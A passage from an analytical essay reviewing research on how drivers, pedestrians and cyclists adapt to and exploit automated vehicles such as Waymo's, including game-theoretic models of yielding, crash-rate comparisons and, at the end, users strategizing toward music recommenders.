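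Two other field tests examined car-following, on which the Delft test had found no effect. *Integration of automated vehicles in mixed traffic* analyses a Texas A&M University experiment in which nine drivers followed an automated Chevrolet Bolt. The Bolt reproduced a human driver's speeds in one condition and used its own in the other, and drivers kept shorter headways when it used its own. This comparison isolates the AV's driving style, the reverse of what the Delft test did. In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) had ten drivers follow an AV that was recognisable in some runs and looked like any other car in the rest. According to a summary by Soni and colleagues, drivers who believed in AVs followed them more closely than they followed HDVs, sceptics kept a greater distance, and those with no strong view did neither.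 If that holds for more than ten people, the average headway behind AVs will depend partly on how many local drivers believe in them.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Researchers get larger samples from recordings that AV companies have published. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of scenes recorded by the sensors of Waymo's AVs in American cities. They searched 25,906 nine-second scenes for moments when a human driver changed lanes and ended up less than 25 metres ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's AVs and 3,172 in front of nearby HDVs. They measured the gap from the rear of the car cutting in to the front of the vehicle behind, at the instant the car entered the lane.

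Drivers who cut in left a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of the AV and 9.57 metres in front of HDVs. The difference is statistically clear but moderate in size. For a randomly chosen cut-in of each kind, the gap in front of the AV would be smaller about 57% of the time. An AV's model of human drivers would be miscalibrated if it were based on HDV data, because it would predict that 51.8% of cut-ins leave less than 10 metres, when 68.0% of those in front of the AV do.

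| Gap when the car enters the lane | In front of the AV | In front of an HDV |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

In the full distribution, very short gaps are less common in front of the AV by more than a third, although they should be more common if drivers had become bolder across the board. The gaps in front of the AV are concentrated between 5 and 10 metres. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the AV's reliable braking prevents the most extreme cases. Braking could affect a gap measured at the moment of entry only if the AV had already begun to slow as the other car drifted towards its lane, which is possible.

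Speed is an obvious alternative explanation. Cars cutting in front of the AV were travelling at a median of 51.7 km/h, compared with 37.7 km/h for those cutting in front of HDVs, so the two sets of events come from partly different kinds of road. Alhuraish and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only events in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gap was 7.51 metres for the 291 remaining cut-ins in front of the AV and 9.25 metres for the 1,007 in front of HDVs, so speed alone is unlikely to account for the difference. Traffic density might, because the comparison vehicles could be up to 75 metres from the AV, and the space between cars can differ considerably between two places where traffic moves at the same speed.

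Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Drivers may be exploiting AVs, taking gaps they wouldn't take in front of a human driver because they know the AV won't speed up to block them. Or they may have learned, perhaps without noticing, that AVs brake smoothly and dependably, and so have correctly lowered their estimate of how much room is safe. We can't tell which explanation applies from the length of the gap, because drivers may move in at 7.6 metres for either reason.

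Both readings assume that the drivers knew they were in front of an AV, but the recordings show only the cars' movements and not where the drivers looked. Some drivers surely recognised the sensors on the Waymo's roof, but others may have glanced in a mirror and seen only a car with space ahead of it.

Waymo's cars also complicate the comparison because they tend to follow the vehicle ahead at a longer distance than people do, which leaves openings that a human driver wouldn't have left. Some of the 706 drivers may therefore have changed lanes where they wouldn't have in front of an HDV, in which case the medians compare different sets of manoeuvres. It isn't clear which way this biases the result, because a driver with more space to move into could also leave more space behind their car. To find out, researchers would have to record the gaps that drivers turned down. The counts also don't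 show that people cut in on AVs more often, since each scene contains one recording AV and may contain many HDVs.

The argument that drivers exploit AVs relies on speed. Alhuraish and colleagues report that the speeds of the car cutting in and the vehicle behind it differed by a median of 6.90 km/h when the vehicle behind was an AV and 3.83 km/h when it was human-driven. They describe this as drivers approaching the AV at a higher closing speed. But they subtract the speed of the vehicle behind from that of the car cutting in, so a positive difference means that the car cutting in was faster and was pulling away. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of the AV, the gap was not closing at entry, so time to collision could not be calculated.

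At those median speeds, the gap would grow by about 1.9 metres per second in front of the AV and about 1.1 metres per second in front of an HDV, so the AV would have the longer gap after little more than two seconds. Many of the events may be drivers overtaking a slower car and moving back in. In the 61 cases where the gap in front of the AV was closing, the median time to collision was 10.2 seconds, which was not significantly different from the 8.3 seconds for HDVs. Alhuraish and colleagues also replay one cut-in that they call representative, in which the other car brakes after moving in and the time to collision drops to 1.1 seconds. The AV was already closing on that car at entry, so the example belongs to the unusual 8.6%.

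Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It defines the minimum distance as the smallest separation during the whole lane change, so it can't be larger than the separation at entry. Yet the median minimum distance in front of the AV is 12.10 metres, while the median entry gap is 7.58 metres. The median lane change lasts 0.60 seconds, barely above the 0.5 seconds at which the detection software starts counting, so the software may be detecting something other than complete lane changes. The two-metre difference therefore deserves less confidence than its very small p-value suggests. Alhuraish and colleagues advise adding at least 2 metres to the AV's safety buffer, but a car that gives way even more readily may give drivers more reason to cut in.

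### What the recordings can support

The drivers in the cut-in study were responding to an old version of Waymo's car. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) points out that Waymo has added maps and sensor data since it first released the dataset in 2021, but no new driving. Most of the scenes show how its cars drove before that release. Their driving has since changed, and the WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes them crossing a double line to get round a stopped truck.

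Waymo also processed the recordings in a way that suits training better than measurement. Its software estimates a vehicle's position at each moment using sensor data from both before and after that moment. This produces smooth tracks but can remove sudden braking and hesitation. Zhang and colleagues expect a model fitted to such tracks to understate how much accepted gaps and reaction times vary.

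Zhang and colleagues tested the Waymo dataset against footage from a helicopter that followed driverless taxis through Phoenix and nearby Chandler in January 2023. When a traffic light turned green, the taxis crossed the line about 2 seconds after the car ahead, sooner than any AV in the dataset. For braking to a stop behind another car and for changing lanes, they calculated how much any two manoeuvres differed, after allowing for one being slower or starting later. On average, the taxis' manoeuvres differed more from those in the dataset than the dataset's manoeuvres differed from one another. They conclude that the dataset has too few short headways and too little sharp braking.

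The Phoenix sample is small, with 7 starts by an AV behind a human driver, 38 stops and 13 lane changes. The reported p-values (below 0.0001 for stops and 0.0086 for lane changes) are probably too low, because the test shuffles pairs of manoeuvres as if they were independent. Each of the 38 stops appears in 775 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of newer software, different streets and different cameras.

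This evidence bears only indirectly on the cut-in study. The helicopter study compared how AVs stop and change lanes, not how people cut in on them. Smoothing would affect the tracks of cars in front of both AVs and HDVs, so it wouldn't necessarily create a difference between them. But if the 2023 AV drove differently from the one in the dataset, the gap people accepted in front of the older one may be a poor guide to what they accept now.

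Several teams found shorter headways behind AVs than behind human-driven vehicles in recordings from Waymo and Lyft AVs, and took this as a sign that drivers had adapted. *Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined other explanations. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) summarises these as bias in what an AV's sensors observe, differences between drivers, and differences in how AVs and human-driven vehicles drive. An AV's sensors record the car right behind it much better than they record two other cars following each other further off. The drivers behind AVs are also different people from the drivers behind human-driven vehicles. And if an AV drives more steadily than a person, a driver may follow it more closely without having changed their idea of a safe distance.

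Location can mislead in a similar way. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) notes that recordings of AVs at different speeds often come from different places. It found shorter headways for AVs following other vehicles at medium and high speeds, but this may partly be because the high-speed recordings were made on highways. Comparisons of people driving behind AVs could have the same problem. A shorter headway in a recording is therefore weak evidence of a new mental model, especially as the Delft test, where the car drove the same way throughout, found no change in following. Drivers may still follow AVs differently from other vehicles.

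### Intersections with stop signs

At intersections where every approach has a stop sign, drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first, so their expectations of each other matter more than in a line of traffic. Rahmani and colleagues found about 2,600 encounters at such intersections in the Waymo and Lyft recordings. For each, they measured the time between the first vehicle leaving the point where the two paths meet and the second arriving there. The table gives the averages in seconds.

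| First to go, then second | Waymo data, crossing | Waymo data, merging | Lyft data, crossing | Lyft data, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 4.08 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| AV, then human | 3.83 | 3.43 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| Human, then AV | 5.33 | 4.73 | 7.35 | 7.08 |

Automated cars, particularly Lyft's, left the longest time gaps when they went second. People who went second left a shorter gap after an automated car than after another person. This difference is clear for Lyft's cars, but for Waymo's it could be due to chance when paths crossed, and the two statistical tests gave conflicting results for merging.

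Rahmani and colleagues attribute these smaller margins to confusion rather than confidence in the AV. They think people couldn't tell whether it was giving way or setting off, and so slowed down late. They also found that the second driver would have had to brake harder to avoid a collision when the first vehicle was an AV. In Lyft's crossings, for example, the required braking was 0.88 metres per second squared compared with 0.61, though even the higher figure is gentle. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes the same confusion in videos of self-driving cars on public roads, where a car halts and others can't tell whether it is yielding to them. A short margin can therefore come from a mistaken or missing mental model as well as from an accurate one. Clearer signals would help a confused driver, but might only make it easier for a driver who understands the AV to exploit it.

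The best sign of exploitation in these data comes from predicting, moment by moment, which vehicle would reach the meeting point first if neither changed speed. Drivers who went ahead of a Lyft AV had often been on course to arrive second. This was less common with Waymo's cars, which approached the intersection much as people do. Rahmani and colleagues infer that drivers took advantage of Lyft's more cautious cars. However, the predicted order can also switch because the AV slows down on its own, without the other driver doing anything unusual. The recordings come from different places too, Lyft's from Palo Alto and Waymo's from six cities. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to assume that people respond to all AVs alike, because they may respond to the way a particular company's cars drive.

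### Pedestrians and cyclists

Researchers began to study pedestrians before driverless cars were on the streets. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver in a car-seat costume and filmed people who met the apparently empty car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The pedestrians reported seeing no driver but still managed the encounter. The study had 67 participants and was mainly a trial of the method. It observed people meeting such a car for the first time.

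The best recent field evidence on people who regularly meet these cars comes from interviews. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars operate. Of the 34 who said how often they met one on foot, 26 did so at least once a week. The most common response was caution. Nineteen of the 52 said they were more careful or hesitant around driverless cars, and 17 said they waited and let the car pass. Ten described people taking advantage of the cars by cutting them off, stepping out in front of them or deliberately slowing them down.

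One person told the interviewer, "I can definitely merge in front of that robot car", and added that pedestrians could count on it to stop as well. Another would wait until the last second and then step off the kerb to make the car brake. A cyclist had ridden very slowly in front of one of Cruise's cars to see what it would do, and the car slowed to a stop. Nordhoff and colleagues counted what people mentioned in interviews, so these numbers don't measure how common each behaviour is on the street. People may also admit to caution more readily than to rudeness. But the interviews do show that people with experience of the cars in the same cities have reached different conclusions. Some believe the car will always stop, while others think it might not see them.

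The second group has some reason for doubt. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that in one week a journalist named Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos that didn't stop for him at a marked crosswalk. Waymo's representatives told him that the software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. Fowler would step onto the crossing, look at the car and wait to see whether it would stop. The software may predict that someone who waits isn't going to cross. If so, the caution that 19 people described could make the car less likely to stop, and each car that drove past would give them more reason to be cautious. One man's recordings can't establish this effect, which is the opposite of the usual worry that people will walk out because they trust the car.

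There is less evidence about cyclists. Soni and colleagues mention a Dutch experiment with video animations in which people who had read negative information about AVs said more often that they would give way to them. The experiment measured stated intentions rather than behavior in traffic.

### Following the same people for years

All of these studies observed people only briefly. The Delft test gave each man his encounters in a single session, and the Waymo scenes are too short to show the same driver meeting an AV twice. In the Delft test, the men who had to speed up to overtake the supposed AV pulled back in closer to it with each encounter, which is the closest thing to a learning curve in these studies. Those who passed it without first slowing down showed no such trend. With so few runs, the men may have been getting used to the test road rather than to the AV.

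Suppose the median gap in front of AVs in a city shrinks from 9.5 to 7.5 metres over three years. Every driver may have grown a little bolder, cautious drivers may have stopped changing lanes near AVs and so dropped out of the data, or the company may have updated its software so that the cars follow more closely. A new sample of drivers each year would show the same 2-metre drop in all three cases. Following the same drivers would separate the first explanation from the second by showing whether each person's own gaps had changed. With a record of software updates, researchers could also check whether gaps shrank steadily or dropped suddenly on the day of an update.

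The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, an American project that recorded ordinary driving, already provides a method, and Alhuraish and colleagues cite lane-change research based on it. In a new version, researchers could fit sensors to volunteers' cars before AVs arrive in their city and record both the gaps drivers take and those they turn down. A camera facing the driver would show whether they had looked at the AV. The comparisons would be each person's behaviour towards HDVs over the same months and the behaviour of drivers in a city that AVs hadn't reached yet.

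Such a study could also separate what people learn from what they already believed. If a driver leaves less room for the first AV they meet, they are acting on an assumption, as were the job applicants who wrote differently for an AI assessor they knew nothing about. If the gap shrinks over the first fifty meetings and then levels off, the driver has learned from the car, and engineers would know roughly how long a model of human behavior stays accurate after AVs arrive. A near miss might widen the gap again, and only repeated measurements of the same person would show by how much and for how long.

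## How a car that always gives way changes the incentives around it

The pedestrians who walked straight at the delivery robot risked only a bruised shin. Stepping in front of a car can be fatal, so it makes sense only if the car is very likely to stop. A simple game shows how much changes when a car always stops rather than nearly always, and what a company would have to give up to make people wait again.

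### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats a meeting between a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk as a game of Chicken, with a collision as the worst outcome. The table gives invented payoffs, in seconds gained or lost. The pedestrian saves b = 10 seconds by crossing at once and loses h = 1,000,000 seconds, or about twelve days, in a collision.

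| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian +10, car −5 | Pedestrian 10 − 1,000,000, car −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 0, car −5 | Pedestrian 0, car 0 |

Two of these outcomes are stable: the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. In each, neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. Which one occurs depends on what the pedestrian expects the car to do.

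Let p be the probability that the car yields to a pedestrian who steps out. Crossing brings a certain benefit b and, with probability 1 − p, a harm h, so it is worth b − (1 − p)h on average. Waiting is worth nothing, so the pedestrian gains on average by crossing when (1 − p)h is less than b. With the numbers above, this is true if the car fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases.

Suppose human drivers fail to stop one time in 1,000. A pedestrian who steps out then saves 10 seconds but loses an average of 1,000, so the pedestrian should wait. If an automated car fails one time in a million, the average loss is 1 second, and the pedestrian should cross. If the car never fails, the average loss is zero, so anyone who would save time by crossing should always cross, even a frail person with a very large h.

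UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, also reports that the pedestrian in his model gives way to a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving car, knowing that it won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law. Maclean's adds that Volvo and Google would need cars that avoid touching anyone, because they had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their cars.

Millard-Ball concluded, as UC Santa Cruz also reports, that pedestrians could act "with impunity" and that neighbourhoods might become better places to walk. But having to give way would slow the cars down in cities, which could put people off using them. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a post about the research, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. Whether this is a problem depends partly on how the time passengers lose is weighed against the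 time pedestrians save. Pedestrians at a marked crosswalk are also often only taking the priority the law already gives them.

The game also explains why records of pedestrians who waited can mislead an automated car. Suppose a company films 1,000 pedestrians at the kerb as human drivers approach, and 950 of them wait. If drivers fail to stop one time in 1,000, only people who would save more than 1,000 seconds gain by crossing, such as someone about to miss a train. The company trains its human model on this footage, and the model predicts a 95% chance that a pedestrian will wait. But if the automated car fails to stop only one time in a million, anyone who would save more than a second gains by crossing. Once people learn how reliably the car stops, most of the 950 have reason to step out. The footage doesn't record the danger that made people wait, so filming another million people on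 the same streets would make the company more confident in the 95% figure without correcting it.

This error can also make the car less safe. If the model predicts that a pedestrian will wait, the car keeps its speed and has to brake later if the pedestrian steps out. At 40 km/h, a car braking hard needs about 9 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. A pedestrian who steps out 6 metres ahead because the car "always stops" is too close for it to stop in time.

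### Commitment, variable behaviour and fines

To make people wait, a company has to lower p, add some other cost to stepping out, or change what people believe about p.

A self-driving car company could publicly commit its cars to a policy, such as always taking their turn at a four-way stop. This would help drivers who only want to know who goes first. It would do less to stop drivers who want to push in, because no company can credibly commit to hitting them. Anyone who knows the car still has to brake can go out of turn. Once the policy is public, the company also can't safely change it without telling everyone who relies on it.

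Variable behaviour would make the car harder to rely on. In the example, a car that failed to yield just over once in 100,000 times would make waiting the better choice, but only because it would sometimes hit people. A company could instead have the car sometimes keep rolling towards a pedestrian, but only while it can still stop. Suppose the pedestrian then steps back and loses 5 seconds. Stepping out gains 10 seconds if the car yields and loses 5 if it doesn't, so waiting is better only if the car keeps rolling more than two times in three. Even then, people who realised that it would still brake at the last moment could just keep walking.

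Unpredictable cars would also make it harder for well-meaning people to know when to cross. Researchers accept this drawback in experiments. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) notes that participants may step straight into the road if they expect the car always to stop. In 22 of the 31 studies it covers, the car could either yield or keep going.

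Police could fine people who go out of turn. If a fine equals an hour's pay, it is worth 3,600 seconds of a person's time, so the chance of getting one has to exceed 1 in 360 to outweigh saving 10 seconds. Officers could rarely watch that many crossings, so enforcement would probably rely on the cars' cameras, and robotaxi companies would be gathering evidence against passers-by. Fines also can't apply where the pedestrian has the right of way.

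### Hiding that a car is automated

People can exploit an automated car's caution only if they can tell it is automated. According to The Drive, Millard-Ball points out that pedestrians who can't tell automated cars from others may wait to make sure a car has seen them.

In the example, hiding which cars are automated would work until about 99% of them are. Pedestrians who can't tell the cars apart face the average failure rate of all cars. Human drivers fail one time in 1,000, so the average stays above the threshold of 1 in 100,000 until that point. However, pedestrians would wait for cars that would have stopped for them, and would lose a cue that could help them predict what a car will do.

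Disguising a self-driving car is also hard. Waymo's cars have visible sensors on the roof, and people can also recognise a car by its distinctive driving style, just as players in the prisoner's dilemma seem to have recognised unlabelled AI agents by their unconditional cooperation.

### Bullying on a one-lane bridge

A car can also respond to what a particular person has done. Cooper, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), using an online game in which a participant and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started nearer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. They "bullied" the car if they forced it to back off the bridge when it had the right of way, or blocked it until time ran out.

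One group of participants faced a car that always backed off to avoid a collision. The other group faced a car that did the same until a participant bullied it, then punished that person in the next round. If the participant behaved well in that round, the car went back to cooperating.

To work out the punishment, Cooper and colleagues used an idea from Stackelberg games, in which a leader fixes a policy and a follower chooses the best response to it. If π is the car's policy and M(π) is the driver's best response, the car chooses π to maximise its own score, V_car(π, M(π)), while keeping the driver's score, V_driver(π, M(π)), at or below a cap θ. With no cap, the car's best policy would be to always cross first. With the harshest punishment, it would block the bridge indefinitely. Cooper and colleagues set the cap at 2 cents, which made the car block the driver for 18 seconds and then finish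 crossing.

In the simplified game behind this calculation, a driver earned about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second, so bullying gained about 2 cents, while the punishment cost 8 to 10. All 16 people who bullied the cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who bullied the punishing car (p = 0.0016), and most participants in the punishing car's group stopped bullying within a few rounds. Only 32% of people who played with the cautious car called their own driving fair, compared with 73% in the other group, which implies that many of the bullies knew they were driving unfairly.

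The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the punishment from that of the car's horn, which sounded while a participant was bullying the car and throughout the punishing round. Cooper and colleagues noticed that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car was behaving as it did. Participants also met the same car 20 times in a row and couldn't get hurt. In a city, a driver who cuts off a robotaxi may not meet that car again for months. The company would have to track individual drivers across its whole fleet or punish strangers for what others had done. A car that blocks a road for 18 seconds also holds up everyone behind it.

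### Always-yield, never-yield and responsive cars

A milder option is a car that yields or goes depending on what the other driver does. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared such a car with one that always yields and one that never does, in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Fifty drivers from New York City each met an automated car 12 times at an intersection with yield signs. The car matched their speed so that both arrived at about the same time. The always-yield car slowed and crept to the edge of the intersection before going on, while the never-yield car drove straight through. The responsive car decided when to go using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

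The always-yield car made people the most hesitant, about 0.4 points more on a five-point scale than either of the other cars. The never-yield car caused the most stress and the responsive car the least. Some drivers couldn't tell whether the creeping car was waiting for them or slowly crossing. One said it was like meeting Waymos in San Francisco, where driver and car would both freeze for up to 30 seconds until the driver went first.

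Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, used the same data and counted who crossed first. The table shows their counts as percentages.

| Share of trials in which the person crossed first | Always-yield car | Responsive car | Never-yield car |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 76% | 58% | 5% |
| Car had right of way | 72% | 45% | 4% |
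| Person had right of way | 81% | 69% | 5% |

Having the right of way raised people's share of first crossings by 24 percentage points with the responsive car but only 9 with the always-yield car. The crossing game predicts such a difference, because who has the right of way hardly matters if the car will yield regardless. But each figure in the lower two rows comes from about 75 trials, so the difference could be due to chance. People also let the always-yield car go first in almost a quarter of trials, so its caution often didn't save them time.

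Broaddus and colleagues also fitted a separate model of drivers' acceleration for each type of car they encountered. When a driver and an oncoming always-yield car were both turning left and the always-yield car ended up going first, the modeled drivers sped up, braked and waited, then sped up again. With the other two types of car, they held back from the start. A model of human drivers fitted to encounters with one car's policy may therefore be wrong for another's, even if the drivers are the same.

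The study tests the clarity of a car's behavior better than it tests whether people exploit a car that always yields. The three cars looked identical and appeared in random order, so people couldn't learn that a particular one would always yield. An always-yield car that came to a full stop might have caused less hesitation than one that crept forward. The responsive car's advantage resembles the finding that fair AI agents drew more cooperation than always-cooperative ones, but people may have preferred the responsive car simply because it drove in a familiar way.

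### Waymo's change of driving style

Waymo's cars at first came close to always giving way. In the NPR interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (WUKY, 2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that if you and a Waymo reached a four-way stop together, it would always let you go first. Some drivers took advantage of this. In *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* (InsideEVs, undated), a driver, Riley Rojas, says she goes first even when it isn't her turn because she knows the car will stop.

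By June 2025, the cars were becoming more assertive. SFist described them starting to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared it, as many human drivers do. Waymo's David Margines said that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because other people expect such driving. He also said the change had made the cars safer, citing company data that SFist had not seen.

That December, Waymo's Chris Ludwick said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco, where the streets get very busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He didn't say that Waymo was responding to drivers like Rojas. The comparison with a nice guy tired of people taking advantage of him is Bindley's.

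A San Francisco driver saw two Waymos change lanes in a tunnel and thought they drove like aggressive taxi drivers. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn. InsideEVs quoted commenters who guessed that the cars had learned bad habits from Austin's drivers. Waymo said that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and come to a full stop, and Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking. The company has confirmed that it made the cars more assertive, but not that this caused any particular manoeuvre or that the cars learned the style from local drivers.

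Marc Schreiber noticed the change while he was using a crosswalk. As soon as he had passed the front of a waiting Waymo, it started to accelerate. He told Bindley that he was "taken off guard" and concluded that the company had made the programming more aggressive. His expectation that the car would wait had probably been accurate until Waymo changed the software.

Margines's claim about predictability may be true for only some people. A visitor who knows only human drivers should find an assertive Waymo easier to predict than a timid one. A local who has spent two years learning that Waymos always wait will find it harder to predict, at least for a while. Locals who learned to exploit the old style are most at risk. Rojas's habit, for example, is safe only if the car still brakes for her in time.

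The new style hasn't ended the old complaints either. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still describes Waymos freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles, causing confusion and traffic jams. People who see both the old and the new behaviour in the same week will struggle to predict what a Waymo will do.

### How low crash rates can hide poor prediction

Even so, Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The study compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence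 interval 60% to 75%).

In San Francisco the gap was only 35%. Waymo's service area there was much smaller than the region the human figures covered, so the comparison is rough.

A car can be this safe and still predict people badly. Suppose it mispredicts 300 of the 1,000 pedestrians it meets but brakes in time for all of them. It makes 300 sudden stops and has no crashes. Crash counts include only the errors that braking, or somebody else's quick reaction, fails to correct. The human comparison group also includes people unfit to drive. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, mentions drivers who are impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A car can crash less often than these drivers without predicting other road users any better than they do.

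Rear-end crashes come closer to measuring how well other drivers predict the car. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers. The confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the data don't clearly establish a reduction. The drivers behind may not have expected the Waymo to stop where it did, or they may have been inattentive, which an automated car can do little about.

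*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares how automated and human-driven vehicles were moving when they crashed, using driverless cars from all companies. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the automated vehicle was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Automated cars may stop where others expect them to keep moving, or they may stop to avoid a collision and are hit anyway. In rear-end crashes, automated cars were standing still less often than human-driven ones (52% and 65%), which counts against the idea that people hit them mainly because they stop in odd places. Jang used an AI model to sort the crash reports by type, and its results matched the official records only 74% of the time.

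Smaller bumps might reveal more, but Teoh and colleagues had to leave most of them out because human drivers rarely report them. Of the 736 incidents they examined from all companies, including some with a safety driver on board, 577 were too minor to include. In 368 of those, the automated vehicle was standing still before impact. The study also ends in December 2024, before the reported change in Waymo's driving style, so it can't show whether the new style made crashes more or less common. In June 2025, US regulators raised the damage threshold for reporting automated-car crashes, so many minor bumps after that date will never enter the federal data.

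## How behaviour aimed at a recommender enters its training data

People who use a recommender often skip a song or like a video to steer what the algorithm learns, and not only because they dislike or like the item. This is called strategization. The altered behaviour goes straight into the data from which the recommender learns people's tastes. A driver who cuts in front of a Waymo can also affect what the company later learns from the recording, but only as a side effect of trying to get into the gap.

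### Naive and strategic users

Recommender designers usually assume that a person's response to an item depends on the item alone. On this view, someone who skips a video would have skipped it whichever algorithm had shown it, so the skip is evidence of their taste. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) call this the exogeneity assumption and model what happens when it fails.

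Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, use a simpler version of the model to define two kinds of user. Let Z_t be the item recommended at step t, B the user's response, such as listening or skipping, and U(Z_t, B) the enjoyment the user gets from that response. A naive user picks whatever is best at that moment:

B_t = argmax_B U(Z_t, B)

A strategic user picks a policy π, a rule for responding to every item, that maximises the expected total over all T recommendations:

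π* = argmax_π E[ U(Z_1, B_1) + U(Z_2, B_2) + … + U(Z_T, B_T) ]

The two users can behave differently because a response now affects which items come later. The expectation depends on what the user believes about the algorithm, which may be wrong. If T is 1, no items come later and the two users behave alike.

Suppose a woman enjoys an old boy-band song, so that hearing it is worth 1 point to her and skipping it is worth 0. Ten songs will follow, and she gets 0.8 points from each of her usual recommendations but only 0.2 from another boy-band song. She believes that six of the ten will be boy-band songs if she listens and none will be if she skips. Listening then gives her 1 + 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.4 points, while skipping gives her 10 × 0.8 = 8. A strategic user would therefore skip the song, while a naive user, who ignores the effect on later recommendations, would listen to it.

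The service records the skip as a sign that she dislikes the song. This is wrong, but the next ten songs it picks suit her better than if she had listened. If the service ignores skips, she misses the song and her recommendations don't improve.

### The music-player experiment

A platform can't easily find strategization in its logs, because a like given out of pleasure looks the same as a like given to steer the algorithm. Cen and colleagues therefore built a music player with 196 songs from the top-song lists of 16 genres. The player chose songs at random, whatever the listener did. If it had responded to listeners, people who behaved differently would have heard different songs, and the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the songs from that of strategization. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding 28 with technical problems, 50 who failed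 attention checks and 15 with extreme values.

Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip, restart or jump ahead within a song. For the first session, everyone read instructions to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, one group read the same instructions again, another read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and a third read that it would give more weight to how long they listened. These descriptions changed what people believed about the algorithm.

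The researchers also varied the incentive by telling half the participants at the start that the study would end with personalised recommendations, and the other half only that its purpose was to learn what people in general like. Expecting recommendations corresponds to a larger T in the formula.

The table shows how each piece of information changed behaviour in the second session. The first two columns compare people who got a description of the algorithm with those who got none, and the last compares people who expected recommendations with those who didn't.

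| Measure | Told that likes count more | Told that listening time counts more | Expected recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips in the first 5 seconds | No clear change | No clear change | +3.0 |
| Other clicks, such as pause | No clear change | No clear change | +6.9 |
| Average listening time (log) | No clear change | No clear change | −0.2 |
| Spread of listening times (log) | −0.2 (p = 0.06) | +0.2 (p = 0.06) | −0.3 |

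People who read that likes counted more gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 for people who read that listening time counted more. That is 1.83 times as many, though the paper's text gives the figure as 80% more and its abstract as 1.9 times as many.

People who expected recommendations spent roughly a fifth less time on each song (a drop of 0.2 on the log scale) and gave more ratings. This fits the idea that they sacrificed some listening to give the algorithm more to learn from.

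The effects on the spread of listening times are less certain. Someone who believes that listening time counts should stay longer with favourites and leave other songs sooner, which would raise the spread without changing the average. The results were in that direction, but they weren't significant after correcting for the number of tests. The paper's limitations section nevertheless describes the change as significant among people who were told about likes.

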